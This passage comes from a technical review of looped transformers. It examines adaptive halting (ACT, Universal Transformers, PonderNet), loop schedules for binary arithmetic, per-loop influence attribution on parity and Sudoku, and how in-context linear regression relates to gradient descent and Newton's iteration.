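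Graves also trained networks to predict Wikipedia text character by character. The networks used more loops at spaces and full stops, but not on strings of ID digits, which they could not have predicted with any amount of computation. A learned halting rule seems to respond to whether another loop will reduce the error, not necessarily to how many steps an algorithm has left.

### A separate stopping point for every token

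*Universal Transformers* (Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues, 2018) applied ACT to a looped transformer. Each position in the sequence has its own running sum and stops separately. Once a position stops, the network copies its state unchanged into the later loops, where other positions can still read it. The process ends when every position has stopped or the network reaches the maximum number of loops.

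The paper tested the model on copying, reversing and adding strings of digits, with training on strings of length 40 and tests on length 400. These are the percentages of characters and of whole strings that each model got right:

| Task | Ordinary transformer, characters | Universal Transformer, characters | Ordinary transformer, whole strings | Universal Transformer, whole strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
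| Copying | 53 | 91 | 3 | 35 |
| Reversing | 13 | 96 | 6 | 46 |
| Addition | 7 | 34 | 0 | 2 |

Looping helped a lot, but the model did not learn a general procedure for addition. Dehghani and colleagues report only accuracy for these tasks, so we can't tell from the results whether longer strings took more loops.

They do report ponder times for bAbI, a set of 20 short question-answering tasks. A bAbI story might say that John picked up the apple and that John went to the office, and then ask where the apple is. This question has two supporting facts. The natural algorithm looks up who has the apple and then where that person went, so one might expect one loop per fact. These are the average ponder times:

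| Supporting facts | Mean ponder time | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 3.8 | 2.2 |

Dehghani and colleagues conclude that the model adjusts its number of steps to the number of facts. The average does rise, but by only 0.8 or 0.7 loops per extra fact, and the spreads are at least as large as these differences.

The averages also cover every position in the input. Each sentence of the story is one position, including sentences irrelevant to the question. In the three-fact tasks, many positions stopped after one or two loops and only a few ran for longer. If, for example, six positions in ten stopped after 2 loops, two after 6 and two after 7, the mean would be 3.8 and the standard deviation 2.2, as in the table, but no position would have used three or four loops.

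The stories with three supporting facts are also much longer, so the extra loops could come from searching through more sentences. A better test would keep story length constant and record the ponder time at the question's position.

The attention patterns give some support to the idea of successive lookups. Attention covered the story almost evenly in the first loop and narrowed to the relevant sentences in later ones. However, the published maps for one question that requires two facts cover four loops, and nobody altered the intermediate states to test whether the answer depended on them.

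Halting can also improve a model without matching its loop count to an algorithm's steps. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the Universal Transformer with halting averaged 8.2 loops and had a perplexity, a measure of prediction error, of 142. Models fixed at 8 and 9 loops had perplexities of 202 and 239. Dehghani and colleagues suggest that halting may act as a regularizer, a constraint in training that helps a network perform better on new inputs.

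### PonderNet

Banino, Balaguer and Blundell (2021), in *PonderNet*, replaced ACT's running sum with probabilities. After each loop, the network produces λ_n, the probability of stopping at loop n if it has not stopped earlier. The overall probability of stopping at loop n is then

p_n = λ_n ∏_{j<n} (1 − λ_j)

The product is the probability of getting past all the earlier loops. With the values from the ACT example, 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, the probabilities of stopping at the first four loops are 0.1, 0.27, 0.252 and 0.189. ACT would always stop at loop 4, while PonderNet would go on to a fifth loop with probability 0.189. After each loop, the trained network stops with probability λ_n, so the same input can get a different number of loops on different runs.

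The training loss is

L = Σ p_n ℒ(y, ŷ_n) + β KL(p ‖ p_G)

In the first part, ŷ_n is the network's answer after loop n, y is the correct answer and ℒ measures the error. The sum is the expected error when the network stops. ACT averages the answers and then scores the average, whereas PonderNet scores the answer after each loop and averages the scores. A loop that holds a correct intermediate value but no usable answer therefore adds to the loss if the network has any chance of stopping there. The loss thus rewards reaching the answer early, even if the algorithm wouldn't have it yet.

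The second part pulls the stopping probabilities towards a prior chosen in advance. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ, and β sets the strength of the pull. The prior p_G is a geometric distribution, in which the probability of stopping is the same at every loop:

p_G(n) = λ_p (1 − λ_p)^{n−1}

The prior's mean is 1/λ_p, so λ_p = 0.2 implies about 5 loops. (Cutting the distribution off at a maximum number of loops lowers the mean slightly.) The most likely number is still one loop, with a probability of 0.2.

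Banino and colleagues tested PonderNet on parity using a simple recurrent network, not a transformer. It was more accurate than the same network with ACT and used fewer loops, about 3 on average. They then trained both versions on inputs with 1 to 48 nonzero elements and tested them on inputs with 49 to 96. PonderNet was almost perfectly accurate and its ponder time rose to 5 loops, while ACT did no better than chance.

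The rise from 3 to 5 loops fits the growth claim, but it is hard to tell which algorithm it reflects. Inputs averaged 32.5 nonzero elements in the first experiment and 72.5 in the harder test, or about 11 and 15 elements per loop, which rules out one loop per element. The networks could be using a method that handles large chunks, or one whose loop count grows with the logarithm of the input size, and two averages from separately trained networks aren't enough to tell which.

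On bAbI, PonderNet used the same transformer architecture as the Universal Transformer. Both solved all 20 tasks, with average errors of 0.15% for PonderNet and 0.29% for the Universal Transformer. Banino and colleagues report that solving the tasks took 1,658 steps with PonderNet and 10,161 with the Universal Transformer. The questions and their supporting facts were the same, so the sixfold reduction came from a different way of learning to stop. This means that three facts do not require 3.8 loops.

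The paired-association task also used a transformer, with an added memory. The network sees pairs of images, such as A with B and B with C. It must then choose which of two images belongs with A, and the answer may be C, which never appeared alongside A. PonderNet got 97.9% of these indirect questions right, compared with 85.6% for the Universal Transformer. Direct questions about A and B need one lookup and indirect ones need two, so this task would have been a good test of whether the network uses one loop per lookup. But the paper breaks down only accuracy by question type, not the number of loops.

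### Penalties and priors

The main objection to reading ponder times as step counts is that they depend on the penalty or prior as much as on the task. On Graves's logic task, a high enough penalty reduced the ponder time to a single loop, and the networks then behaved like those without ACT. Ray Chowdhury and Caragea (2024), in *Investigating Recurrent Transformers with Dynamic Halt*, say that a similar penalty on late stopping is typically hard to tune. According to *LT2* (2026), a paper on faster looped transformers, small changes in ACT's penalty can switch a model between stopping every token after one loop and never stopping before the limit. The paper uses a fixed number of loops instead.

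PonderNet was less sensitive to its prior on parity, where the task influenced the loop count more than the prior did. With a prior of 10 loops, it still settled at about 3, and it failed only when the prior was close to one loop.

Other evidence comes from Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, who trained small looped transformers with a budget of six loops. Some had a PonderNet-style gate, which is the part that outputs the stopping probabilities. Others had no gate, and training simply gave the error at each loop a fixed weight. The uniform weights were equal for all loops, and the geometric ones favoured early loops. After training, the models without a gate stopped once they were confident enough in an answer. This is one of several stopping rules that don't have to be learned, along with stopping when the output no longer changes.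 Here are the results on the parity of strings of up to 40 bits:

| Model | Weights or prior | Average loops | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | Uniform | 1.30 | 99.6 |
| No gate | Geometric | 1.24 | 99.0 |
| Linear gate | Uniform | 1.77 | 99.6 |
| Linear gate | Geometric | 1.42 | 98.8 |
| Two-layer gate | Uniform | 2.37 | 99.6 |
| Two-layer gate | Geometric | 2.28 | 98.7 |

Accuracy is almost the same throughout, but the highest loop count is nearly twice the lowest. All the loop counts are far below 40 and well below the six rounds of a parallel scan. These low counts are less surprising given that attention can count the 1s in a single layer.

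Arithmetic expressions with up to 10 operations, calculated modulo 23, gave a similar result. Reaching 98% accuracy took an average of 2.7 loops with uniform weights and 1.5 with geometric weights, so one loop can evidently cover several operations. The block had four layers, which makes 1.5 loops about six layers in sequence.

The task still influenced which inputs got more loops. Learned gates assigned more probability to later loops when the expression had more operations. In the models without a gate, uncertainty after each loop rose almost monotonically with the number of operations (rank correlations of 0.98 to 1.00). So a halting rule can rank inputs correctly by difficulty even when how many loops they get depends on the training settings.

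Even this ordering has another possible explanation. An input with more bits, digits or operations also contains more information to read, so the loops may follow the size of the input instead of the number of dependent steps. A task called ListOps could separate the two. Ray Chowdhury and Caragea give this example:

MAX(1, 3, SUM(4, 5, MIN(9, 7)), 4)

The network has to work out MIN before SUM and SUM before MAX, so the nested expression takes three dependent steps. MAX(1, 3, 4, 5, 9, 7, 4) has the same numbers but takes only one step. If a network consistently used more loops for the nested expression, the reason would be the nesting rather than how many numbers it contains.

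The loop count can grow with the input even without a penalty. Kuo, Chayti and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*, trained a looped transformer with neither a time penalty nor a prior. At each training step, the network drew a stopping loop at random from its learned probabilities, and training made that loop more likely if its error was low. A small bonus kept the probabilities spread out. On binary addition, the likely stopping points moved smoothly towards later loops as the numbers got longer, even beyond the training range of under 20 digits.

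This is some of the best evidence that learned halting can follow the size of a problem, but the model had not learned a reliable method for long additions. On sums of 20 to 60 digits, it got only 45.0% right, even when the experimenters used the correct answer to pick the best loop for each sum. A PonderNet-style version scored 29.4%, and its results varied more between training runs, with a standard deviation of 15.1 percentage points compared with 2.7.

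### Memory and starting values

Sapunov (2026), in *Universal Transformers Need Memory*, applied ACT to very hard Sudoku puzzles, using a block of one layer and a budget of 18 loops. The model has extra tokens that belong to no cell of the puzzle and that it can use as a scratchpad. Without these memory tokens, it solved only about 2.5% of puzzles. The number of loops it used depended on the penalty and on the number of memory tokens:

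| Memory tokens | Time penalty | Average loops | Puzzles solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | None | 17.1 | 56.9 |
| 16 | From the start | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| 16 | Introduced gradually | 11.4 | 57.0 |
| 8 | Introduced gradually | 11.6 | 57.1 |
| 32 | Introduced gradually | 10.3 | 56.9 |
| 64 | Introduced gradually | 8.3 | 54.9 |

The first and third rows are averages of three training runs, and the others come from single runs, so the small differences in accuracy may be noise. But the same kind of puzzle took 17 loops without a penalty on looping and 11 with one, at equal accuracy. More memory also reduced the number of loops, but each loop then processed more tokens, and the total work (tokens multiplied by loops) rose by 16% between 8 and 64 memory tokens. More memory seems to let the model do more in each loop, so the number of loops depends on the width of the computation as well as on the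 puzzle.

The halting unit's starting value also affected whether models learned the task. Graves recommended high initial halting values to avoid very large numbers of loops early in training, but Sapunov found that these can leave a model stuck stopping early, before it has learned anything that needs more loops. Of nine training runs with 8, 16 or 32 memory tokens, only three learned the task with initial halting values of about 0.5, while all nine did with values of about 0.05, which make the model start with many loops.

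A model may also learn to stop when further loops would still be useful. Sapunov trained a model with the gradual penalty, then ran it past the point where its halting rule would have stopped it. Its accuracy was 52% at the end of the 18-loop budget and 66% at 36 loops. The model had learned to stop after about 11 loops on average because the penalty discouraged further loops.

### How halting changes the loops

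A learned gate also affects what the loops compute. PonderNet's loss weights the error at each loop by the probability of stopping there, so a loop where the gate rarely stops gets little direct training to produce an answer. On the arithmetic task, Popescu and colleagues compared models with and without a gate, using the same geometric weighting for both. After all six loops, the model without a gate was right on 100.0% of expressions, compared with 76.1% for the model with one.

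To test whether the gate was bad at choosing when to stop, they froze the trained models and fitted new gates to them. The new gates stopped early with almost no loss of accuracy on models trained without a gate, but did no better than the original gates on models trained with one, so the problem was in the states that the loops produced.

Adding learned halting changes the network, which makes it an awkward tool for finding out how many steps the network needs. The same concern applies to Ouro. *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* (2026) places Ouro's exit gate in the same family as ACT and PonderNet. In the first stage of Ouro's training, the gate and the rest of the model learned together, and the gate's probabilities weighted the error at each loop. In the second stage, the developers froze the rest of the model and trained the gate alone to predict whether one more loop would reduce the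 error.

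## Binary arithmetic with a loop count set by input length

When a network learns when to stop, its loop count depends partly on the penalty or prior used in training. An experimenter can avoid this by setting the loop count from the input length and training the network to give its answer after exactly that many loops. Fan, Du and colleagues (2024) did this in *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* for six tasks, most of them in binary arithmetic. They aimed for length generalization, which means solving longer inputs than any in the training data.

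### Repeating a program that has no loops

RASP is a programming language whose basic operations correspond to what a transformer's layers can do. In 2024, Hattie Zhou and colleagues proposed a smaller version, RASP-L, that keeps only operations a transformer can learn and carry over to longer inputs. A RASP-L program takes a sequence of any length and returns one of the same length. It can transform each symbol separately and copy information from earlier positions to later ones, as attention does. It can't do arbitrary arithmetic on positions, such as finding position 2i from position i. It also has no loops or branches, so it runs the same number of lines on 5 symbols as on 500.

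Hattie Zhou and colleagues found that transformers generalize well to longer inputs on tasks that have a RASP-L program, such as counting and sorting. Parity, addition and copying strings with repeated symbols have no known RASP-L program that predicts the answer one token at a time. Transformers trained on these tasks failed beyond their training lengths.

Fan and colleagues wrote programs for all three tasks that work by repeating one RASP-L operation. They call a task n-RASP-L if such a program exists. For an input x of length n, the program has the form

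answer = P_post(P′(P′(… P′(P_pre(x)) …)))

where P′ is the repeated operation, applied T(n) times. P_pre prepares the input and P_post tidies up the output. A transformer of fixed size can perform P′, so a looped transformer could run the whole program at one repetition per loop. It gives its complete answer after the last loop instead of writing it token by token.

For parity, P′ shifts the input one place to the right and then updates a running answer. The update is XOR, which gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they are the same. The final answer appears at the position of the end marker, right after the last bit. With the input 10110, that position receives the bits one at a time, starting from the last:

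| Loop | Shifted input | Bit at the end marker | Running parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 0 1 1 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0 1 0 1 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 0 1 0 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 0 0 1 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 0 0 0 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 0 0 0 0 | 1 | 1 |

The input has three 1s, an odd number, so the answer is 1. Five bits take five loops.

The copying program shifts the string one place per loop, so after n loops the copy of an n-symbol string begins at the end marker's position. In each loop, the addition program computes each column's sum without the carry, computes the carries separately, and lines up each carry with the next column. A carry can therefore travel one column per loop. For 001 + 111 (1 + 7), the carry passes through every column, and 1000 appears after the fourth loop. Adding n-digit numbers takes n + 1 loops.

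### Six tasks and their loop counts

*Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* sets the following loop counts. The last column gives a length, well beyond the training range, at which the models were still almost perfectly accurate:

| Task | Example | Loops | Layers per loop | Training lengths | Test length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 00011 → 0 | n | 1 | 1–20 | 40 |
| Copying a binary string | 101 → 101 | n | 2 | 1–19 | 35 |
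| Binary addition | 10 + 11 → 101 | n | 3 | 1–19 | 30 |
| Number of 1s, in binary | 1011 → 11 | n | 2 | 1–19 | 24 |
| Binary multiplication | 11 × 110 → 010010 | Product of the two lengths | 4 | 1–11 | 16 |
| Distinct symbols, in order of appearance | 142243 → 1423 | n | 3 | 1–19 | 35 |

In multiplication, the first number has at most two digits and n is the length of the second, so the longest training inputs took 22 loops and the longest test inputs took 32. Fan and colleagues give explicit programs only for parity, copying and addition. Even for addition, they trained the model with n loops, although their program needs n + 1. The model also had to line up the two numbers within those loops, whereas the program does this before its loop starts. The model's loops therefore can't correspond one to one with the program's.

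Each training example consisted of a question, its answer and the number of loops to run. Training compared only the model's final output with the answer, leaving the intermediate states unsupervised. Fan and colleagues still expected the model to learn reusable steps, because the same block has to solve 5-bit inputs in 5 loops, 6-bit inputs in 6, and so on. Training started with the shortest inputs and gradually added longer ones. The model used input injection. Like RASP-L, it had no positional encodings, the signals that usually tell a transformer where each token is.

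### Accuracy on longer inputs

Fan and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if every symbol was right. They tested each length on 6,400 random inputs and averaged over five training runs. On parity, accuracy was nearly perfect at 40 bits, twice the longest training length. On copying and addition, it was nearly perfect on inputs ten symbols longer than any in training, where an ordinary transformer failed.

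That ordinary transformer had 20 times as many layers as the looped block, which gave it about the same effective depth as the looped model at the longest training lengths. A second comparison model also received 20 meaningless "pause" tokens, which let it do more computation before answering. A third always looped the block 20 times. Fixed looping helped with addition, copying and multiplication, and pause tokens helped slightly with counting 1s and listing distinct symbols. All three generalized less well than the model with a variable loop count.

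These three models wrote their answers one token at a time, so they differed from the main model in more than loop count. Fan and colleagues therefore also trained models that gave the whole answer at once. One of them always used the largest number of loops, and it generally did worse than the model whose loops grew with input length. This is the best evidence that the variable loop count itself helps, beyond any benefit from sharing weights between loops. An unlooped model of similar depth struggled with addition even at the training lengths, apparently because such a deep network is hard to train.

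### Stopping by confidence

Most of these results come from models that stopped at the assigned loop count. Fan and colleagues also tried a rule that stops at the loop where the model is most confident:

stopping loop = argmin_t ℒ(f_t(x), ŷ_t)

Here f_t(x) is the model's output after loop t, ŷ_t is the answer it would give at that point, and ℒ measures how far the output is from complete certainty in that answer. The rule doesn't need the correct answer, but the model has to run for the maximum number of loops to find the one with the lowest ℒ, so the rule saves no computation.

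When Fan and colleagues chose one loop for a set of test inputs of the same length, accuracy was nearly perfect on all six tasks. Choosing a loop separately for each input worked almost as well for addition, copying, multiplication and listing distinct symbols, but less well for parity and counting 1s. On the first four tasks, the models kept the answer for a while after reaching it, although training never required this. On parity and counting 1s, the output did not settle, so the choice of loop mattered more.

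If run for extra steps, the parity program would keep its answer, because once all the bits have passed the end marker, further shifts bring in only zeros. The copying and addition programs would lose theirs, because they would keep shifting the result to the right. The trained models did the opposite on all three tasks, so their blocks don't implement exactly the operations in the programs, even though both finish on schedule.

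### A schedule supplied by the experimenters

Fan and colleagues chose the number of loops for each input length, so the high accuracy shows only that a model can use this schedule and extend it to longer inputs. It doesn't show that the model would find the schedule itself, or that the task needs that many loops. They list having to know the number of steps in advance as a limitation of their method.

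Parity doesn't need one loop per bit. The models with learned halting in the last section averaged about two loops on inputs of up to 40 bits, and Zhang and colleagues trained parity models that solve more than one position per loop. Addition can also be done faster, by using a parallel scan to work out the carries in about log2 n rounds. Fan and colleagues did not train their models with other loop counts, such as n/2 or log2 n, so we can't tell how much the learned method depends on the schedule.

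The training objective also allows methods that don't work step by step. For example, a model could find the answer early and hold it until the assigned loop. The parity results make this less likely for that task, because a model that can hold an answer for many loops should also be able to hold it for a few more.

The parity model never ran for more than 20 loops in training, yet its answers were correct after 40, so it can't have learned a separate procedure for each loop count. The block must do something that continues to work when repeated, but we can't tell from accuracy alone whether its state holds the running parity.

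### Measuring influence loop by loop

Kaissis, Mildenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers*, trained a parity model in the same way and examined its states. They decided what to look for using step-decomposed influence, a new method that estimates how training examples affect each loop of the computation.

The method builds on an existing one, TracIn, which estimates how much training on one example, z, helped the model with another, z′. Each example has a gradient, which describes how small changes to the weights would change the model's error on it. If two examples have similar gradients, reducing the error on one also tends to reduce it on the other. TracIn therefore multiplies the two gradients together (as a dot product) and adds up the results over versions of the model saved during training:

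TracIn(z, z′) = Σ_k η_k ∇ℓ(w_k; z) · ∇ℓ(w_k; z′)

Here w_k are the weights of saved version k, η_k is the learning rate at that time and ℓ is the error. A positive result means that training on z helped with z′.

A looped model uses the same weights at every loop, so its gradient is a sum with one term per loop:

∇ℓ(w; z′) = φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_T

φ_t covers only the effect of the weights at loop t. Replacing the full gradient for z′ with φ_t gives the influence on that loop, and the influences on all the loops add up exactly to the TracIn score. The separate influences can reveal effects that cancel in the total. For instance, an example with an influence of +3 on loop 2, −3 on loop 7 and zero on the other loops has a TracIn score of zero.

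Full gradients are too large to store for every example and loop, so Kaissis and colleagues use a random compression that roughly preserves the gradients' dot products. In a test on a 135-million-parameter model, the compression changed the influence values by about 4%.

The scores measure how similar the gradients are, not what the state contains. Kaissis and colleagues therefore use them to form hypotheses about the algorithm, to check by looking at the states directly.

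### A cycle of four states

The parity model had a one-layer block and trained on inputs of up to about 20 bits, but it got every 40-bit test input right. Kaissis and colleagues then gave it a 40-bit string of alternating 0s and 1s and added up the influence of 512 training examples on each loop. The total rose and fell in a four-loop cycle. The model's margin for the correct answer over the wrong one followed the same cycle, rising sharply one loop after the peaks in influence.

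The model appeared to move through a small set of states. Kaissis and colleagues recorded the vector at the answer position after every loop and found that vectors four loops apart pointed in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95 out of a maximum of 1. They sorted the vectors into four clusters and built a transition matrix, a table of how often one cluster follows another. The clusters followed a fixed cycle, with almost no exceptions apart from one cluster repeating at the start.

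One would expect a regular cycle through a few states from an automaton (finite-state machine). The simplest automaton for parity has two states, even and odd. *Transformer Working Memory Enables Regular Language Reasoning and Natural Language Length Extrapolation* (2023) describes its two transitions, in which a 0 keeps the current state and a 1 switches to the other. The paper also reports that the feed-forward layer outputs of a different kind of transformer trained on parity formed two clusters, as one would expect if each cluster represented a transition.

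The alternating string can explain why Kaissis and colleagues found four states instead of two. If the model reads one bit per loop, starting from the end as in the program, the first eight loops go like this:

| Loop | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Running parity | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The bit and the running parity form four combinations, which repeat every four loops. If the model read two bits per loop, each pair would contain a single 1, so the parity would change at every loop and the pattern would repeat every two loops. The four-loop cycle therefore fits a model that processes one bit per loop.

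This result would also fit a model that only counted loops in groups of four, because the parity of an alternating string with a given first bit depends only on its length. Another experiment makes this unlikely. Kaissis and colleagues replaced the model's output layer with a table that assigned an answer to each of the four clusters, and used 256 alternating strings to fill it in. The table gave the right answer for all the other alternating strings they tried, including ones longer than the training inputs, and for about 93% of the random 40-bit strings. A model that only counted loops would be in the same state after loop 40 for every string, so it would get only about half of the random strings right.

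This is good evidence that the model runs a finite-state algorithm on alternating strings. The evidence for other strings is weaker, because the test on random strings used only the state at the final loop, which has to contain the answer whatever algorithm the model runs. Comparing the clusters with the running parity after every loop on random strings would test more directly whether the model's states match the algorithm's. Testing whether the model uses those states would need activation patching, for example swapping an "even" state for an "odd" one halfway through and checking whether the answer flips. Kaissis and colleagues report neither experiment, and they limit their conclusion to specific types of problems and inputs.

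### Harder Sudoku puzzles

The parity model used an assigned loop count for each input length. For Sudoku, Kaissis and colleagues instead drew the number of loops at random during training, from 1 to 64 with a mean of 32, regardless of the puzzle. If harder puzzles benefit more from extra loops in such a model, the training schedule can't be the reason.

They measured difficulty by the number of blank cells, trained the model on the easiest 80% of 10,000 puzzles, and tested it on the rest, which had 46 to 50 blanks. They ran it with 4 to 64 loops and counted a puzzle as solved only if every blank was right. With few loops, accuracy fell much more sharply on the harder puzzles. The paper's text says that accuracy improves up to about 64 loops, but the caption of the accuracy plot describes gains up to about 32 followed by a plateau. Since they tested no more than 64 loops, the experiment can't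 rule out gains beyond that.

These results support a weak version of the growth claim, that harder inputs need more loops. They can't show that the number of loops follows an algorithm's step count, because the number of blanks isn't a step count. Some blanks can be filled immediately from the numbers already in the grid, while others require a long chain of deductions whose length depends on the solving method.

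Kaissis and colleagues also measured influence at each of 32 loops, summing its absolute value over a sample of training puzzles. Influence declined more slowly across loops on the harder test puzzles, which they interpret as a sign that later loops matter more there. But the difference is small. Of the total influence from the harder training puzzles, the last 16 loops accounted for 25.3% on test puzzles with 49 or 50 blanks and 24.9% on those with 46 or 47.

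## Linear regression from examples in the prompt

Many numerical methods start from a rough answer and improve it until it is accurate enough, whereas algorithms for parity and addition end after a definite number of steps. Researchers usually use linear regression to test whether looped transformers can learn such a numerical method. The prompt lists input-output pairs followed by a new input, and the model has to predict the output for that input. Each input x consists of d numbers, and its output is a weighted sum of them, y = wᵀx. The weights w are the same throughout a prompt but change between prompts, so the model has to work them out from the examples.

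With one number per input (d = 1), a prompt might contain the pairs (1, 3) and (2, 6), followed by the input 4. The weight is 3, so the answer is 12. With 20 numbers per input, determining the weights requires at least 20 examples and involves solving 20 equations together.

### Gradient descent and Newton's iteration

Let X be the matrix with one example input per row, and y the column of the n outputs. With the averages S = XᵀX/n and c = Xᵀy/n, the weights are

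w = S⁻¹c

This is the least-squares solution, which has the smallest total squared error. Calculating it directly requires inverting the matrix S, which is harder for a transformer to learn than multiplying matrices.

Gradient descent needs only multiplication. It starts with all the weights at zero and repeatedly moves them in a direction that reduces the error:

w_{t+1} = w_t + A(c − Sw_t)

The matrix A is the preconditioner, which sets the size and direction of each step. A good one is close to S⁻¹. In the simplest version, A is a single number, the step size.

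Newton's iteration improves an estimate M of the inverse and multiplies it by c to get the weights:

M_{k+1} = 2M_k − M_kSM_k

In the example, S is 2.5 and c is 7.5. If A and M₀ are both 0.32, one step of gradient descent and Newton's starting guess both give a weight of 2.4. This is a fifth too low, so the residual (the error as a fraction of the true weight) is 0.2. Three more steps of each method give:

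| Further steps | Gradient descent: weight | Residual | Newton: weight | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4 | 0.2 | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 2.88 | 0.04 | 2.88 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 2.976 | 0.008 | 2.9952 | 0.0016 |
| 3 | 2.9952 | 0.0016 | 2.9999923 | 0.0000026 |

Gradient descent multiplies the residual by 0.2 at every step, ending at 0.2⁴. Newton's iteration squares it, ending at 0.2⁸.

Newton's second step gives the same weight as gradient descent's third. When A = M₀, k steps of Newton's iteration give exactly the weights that gradient descent reaches after 2ᵏ steps from zero. Newton's iteration therefore skips intermediate steps of gradient descent, much as pointer doubling skips intermediate steps of a walk.

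With more than one dimension, the speed also depends on the condition number κ, the largest eigenvalue of S divided by the smallest. κ is high when the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports that reaching an error of ε takes on the order of κ log(1/ε) steps of gradient descent but only log κ + log log(1/ε) steps of Newton's method. Both counts depend on the required accuracy, unlike the step count of parity.

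### One layer, looped 20 times

In *Looped Transformers Are Better at Learning Learning Algorithms*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained a looped transformer on problems with 20 dimensions and 40 examples. The model looped a single ordinary layer and used input injection. During training, they ran b = 20 loops and averaged the squared error over the last 15. The model therefore had to give good answers from about the fifth loop on, but its training did not specify a method.

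The looped model was almost as accurate as least squares. It matched an ordinary 12-layer transformer while using 0.79 million parameters instead of 9.48 million. With only 12 loops, the same effective depth as that transformer, it did worse. In another comparison, one layer needed about 20 loops to match an untied model with 8 layers. On average, a loop therefore achieved less than half as much as a layer, probably because the same weights have to work at every stage.

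The answer settled before the model had run for all b loops of its training budget. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the loss, which requires the model to reach the target within b loops. Models trained with a smaller b converged faster, but if b was too small, the answer got worse when the model ran for longer than in training. A larger b slowed convergence only up to a point, and models trained with budgets of 40 and 50 loops converged at similar speeds. The number of loops before the answer settles therefore depends partly on the training budget, as Zhang and colleagues also found when they measured this in group-product models.

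To see what the state contained, Yang and colleagues trained a probe, a small two-layer network, on the state after each loop. The probe predicted either Xᵀy, which gives the direction of the first gradient step, or the least-squares weights. Both predictions improved loop by loop. In the ordinary transformer, they were best at around layer 10 and then got worse. Control probes trained on prompts whose weights were all 1 and tested on random weights did worse, so the original probes were using information about each prompt's own weights.

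This is evidence of gradual refinement, but not of gradient descent. A probe for the least-squares weights should improve under any method that converges to them. Xᵀy is the same at every step of gradient descent, so there is no reason to expect gradient descent to make it easier to read. A closer test of the claimed match would probe for w_t, the estimate gradient descent reaches after t steps.

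### Budgets and difficulty

Yang and colleagues also trained looped models on other kinds of functions. For each kind, they looked for the smallest budget that kept the answer stable when the model ran for longer than in training:

| Function to learn from the prompt | Parameters | Loops (b) | Loops in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 20 | 20 | 15 |
| Sparse linear | 20, of which 3 are not zero | 20 | 10 |
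| Decision tree of depth 4 | 31 | 70 | 15 |
| Two-layer neural network | 2,100 | 12 | 5 |

Yang and colleagues suggest that these budgets measure how difficult a task is for a looped transformer. By that measure, the neural network was the easiest task because it needed the fewest loops. Yet neural networks are harder to learn than linear functions by the usual standards, and this one has over a hundred times as many parameters. The researchers call this result counterintuitive and have no explanation for it.

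The loop budgets are also rough. For decision trees, the researchers tried only 12, 50, 70 and 100 loops. They tried no budget below 12 for any task, so the neural network might have managed with fewer. The budgets don't correspond to an obvious step count either. Following a tree of depth 4 takes only four decisions, so the 70 loops must mostly go into working out the tree from the examples, which many different procedures could do.

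### Larger inputs

If a model has learned a general algorithm for regression, it should work on inputs outside the training distribution. The looped model did better than the ordinary one on some of these inputs, such as those that varied more in some directions than in others. But when Yang and colleagues multiplied all the inputs by 3, it did worse than the ordinary 12-layer model. With inputs multiplied by 2, it was about as good as an ordinary model with four layers. They conclude that the looped model imitates an iterative method only on the kind of data it was trained on.

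This rules out a general solver, but not gradient descent with a step size fitted to the training data. In the small example, multiplying the inputs by 3 makes S nine times as large. With A still at 0.32, gradient descent then multiplies the error by −6.2 at each step, and the first two estimates of the weight are 21.6 and −112.3. A network with a fixed step size stored in its weights would diverge in this way, while a program that calculates its step size from the examples would not.

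The looped model's final error is better evidence that it does not implement an exact algorithm. On sparse linear functions with 40 examples, least squares had an error of about 8 × 10⁻¹⁴, compared with 0.0006 for the looped model. Gradient descent would keep improving with more steps, but the model's error stops falling at what Yang and colleagues call an error floor.

### A gradient step in every loop

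In a simpler model, one can calculate what each loop does. Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues (2024), in *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?*, studied a looped transformer with one attention layer, no softmax and no feed-forward part. Each example has a column that contains its input x_i and a number r_i, which starts as the output y_i. The new input x_q also has a column, whose number starts at zero. The loop leaves the inputs alone and updates the number in every column j:

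r_j ← r_j − (1/n) Σᵢ rᵢ xᵢᵀAx_j

The sum runs over the examples only, and A is a matrix of trained weights.

Suppose that after t loops, each r_i is the part of the output that the current weights don't explain, y_i − w_tᵀx_i. This is true at the start, when w₀ = 0 and r_i = y_i. The average of r_i x_i over the examples is then c − Sw_t, the same expression as in gradient descent. For a symmetric A, the update becomes

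r_j ← y_j − w_tᵀx_j − (c − Sw_t)ᵀAx_j = y_j − w_{t+1}ᵀx_j

where w_{t+1} = w_t + A(c − Sw_t). So every loop performs one step of gradient descent with preconditioner A. In the column for the new input, which has no y, the number is −w_tᵀx_q, and the model outputs it with the sign reversed.

With the examples (1, 3) and (2, 6), the new input 4 and A = 0.32, the first three loops are:

| Loop | Weight | Number for (1, 3) | Number for (2, 6) | Number for input 4 |
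|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 1.2 | −9.6 |
| 2 | 2.88 | 0.12 | 0.24 | −11.52 |
| 3 | 2.976 | 0.024 | 0.048 | −11.904 |

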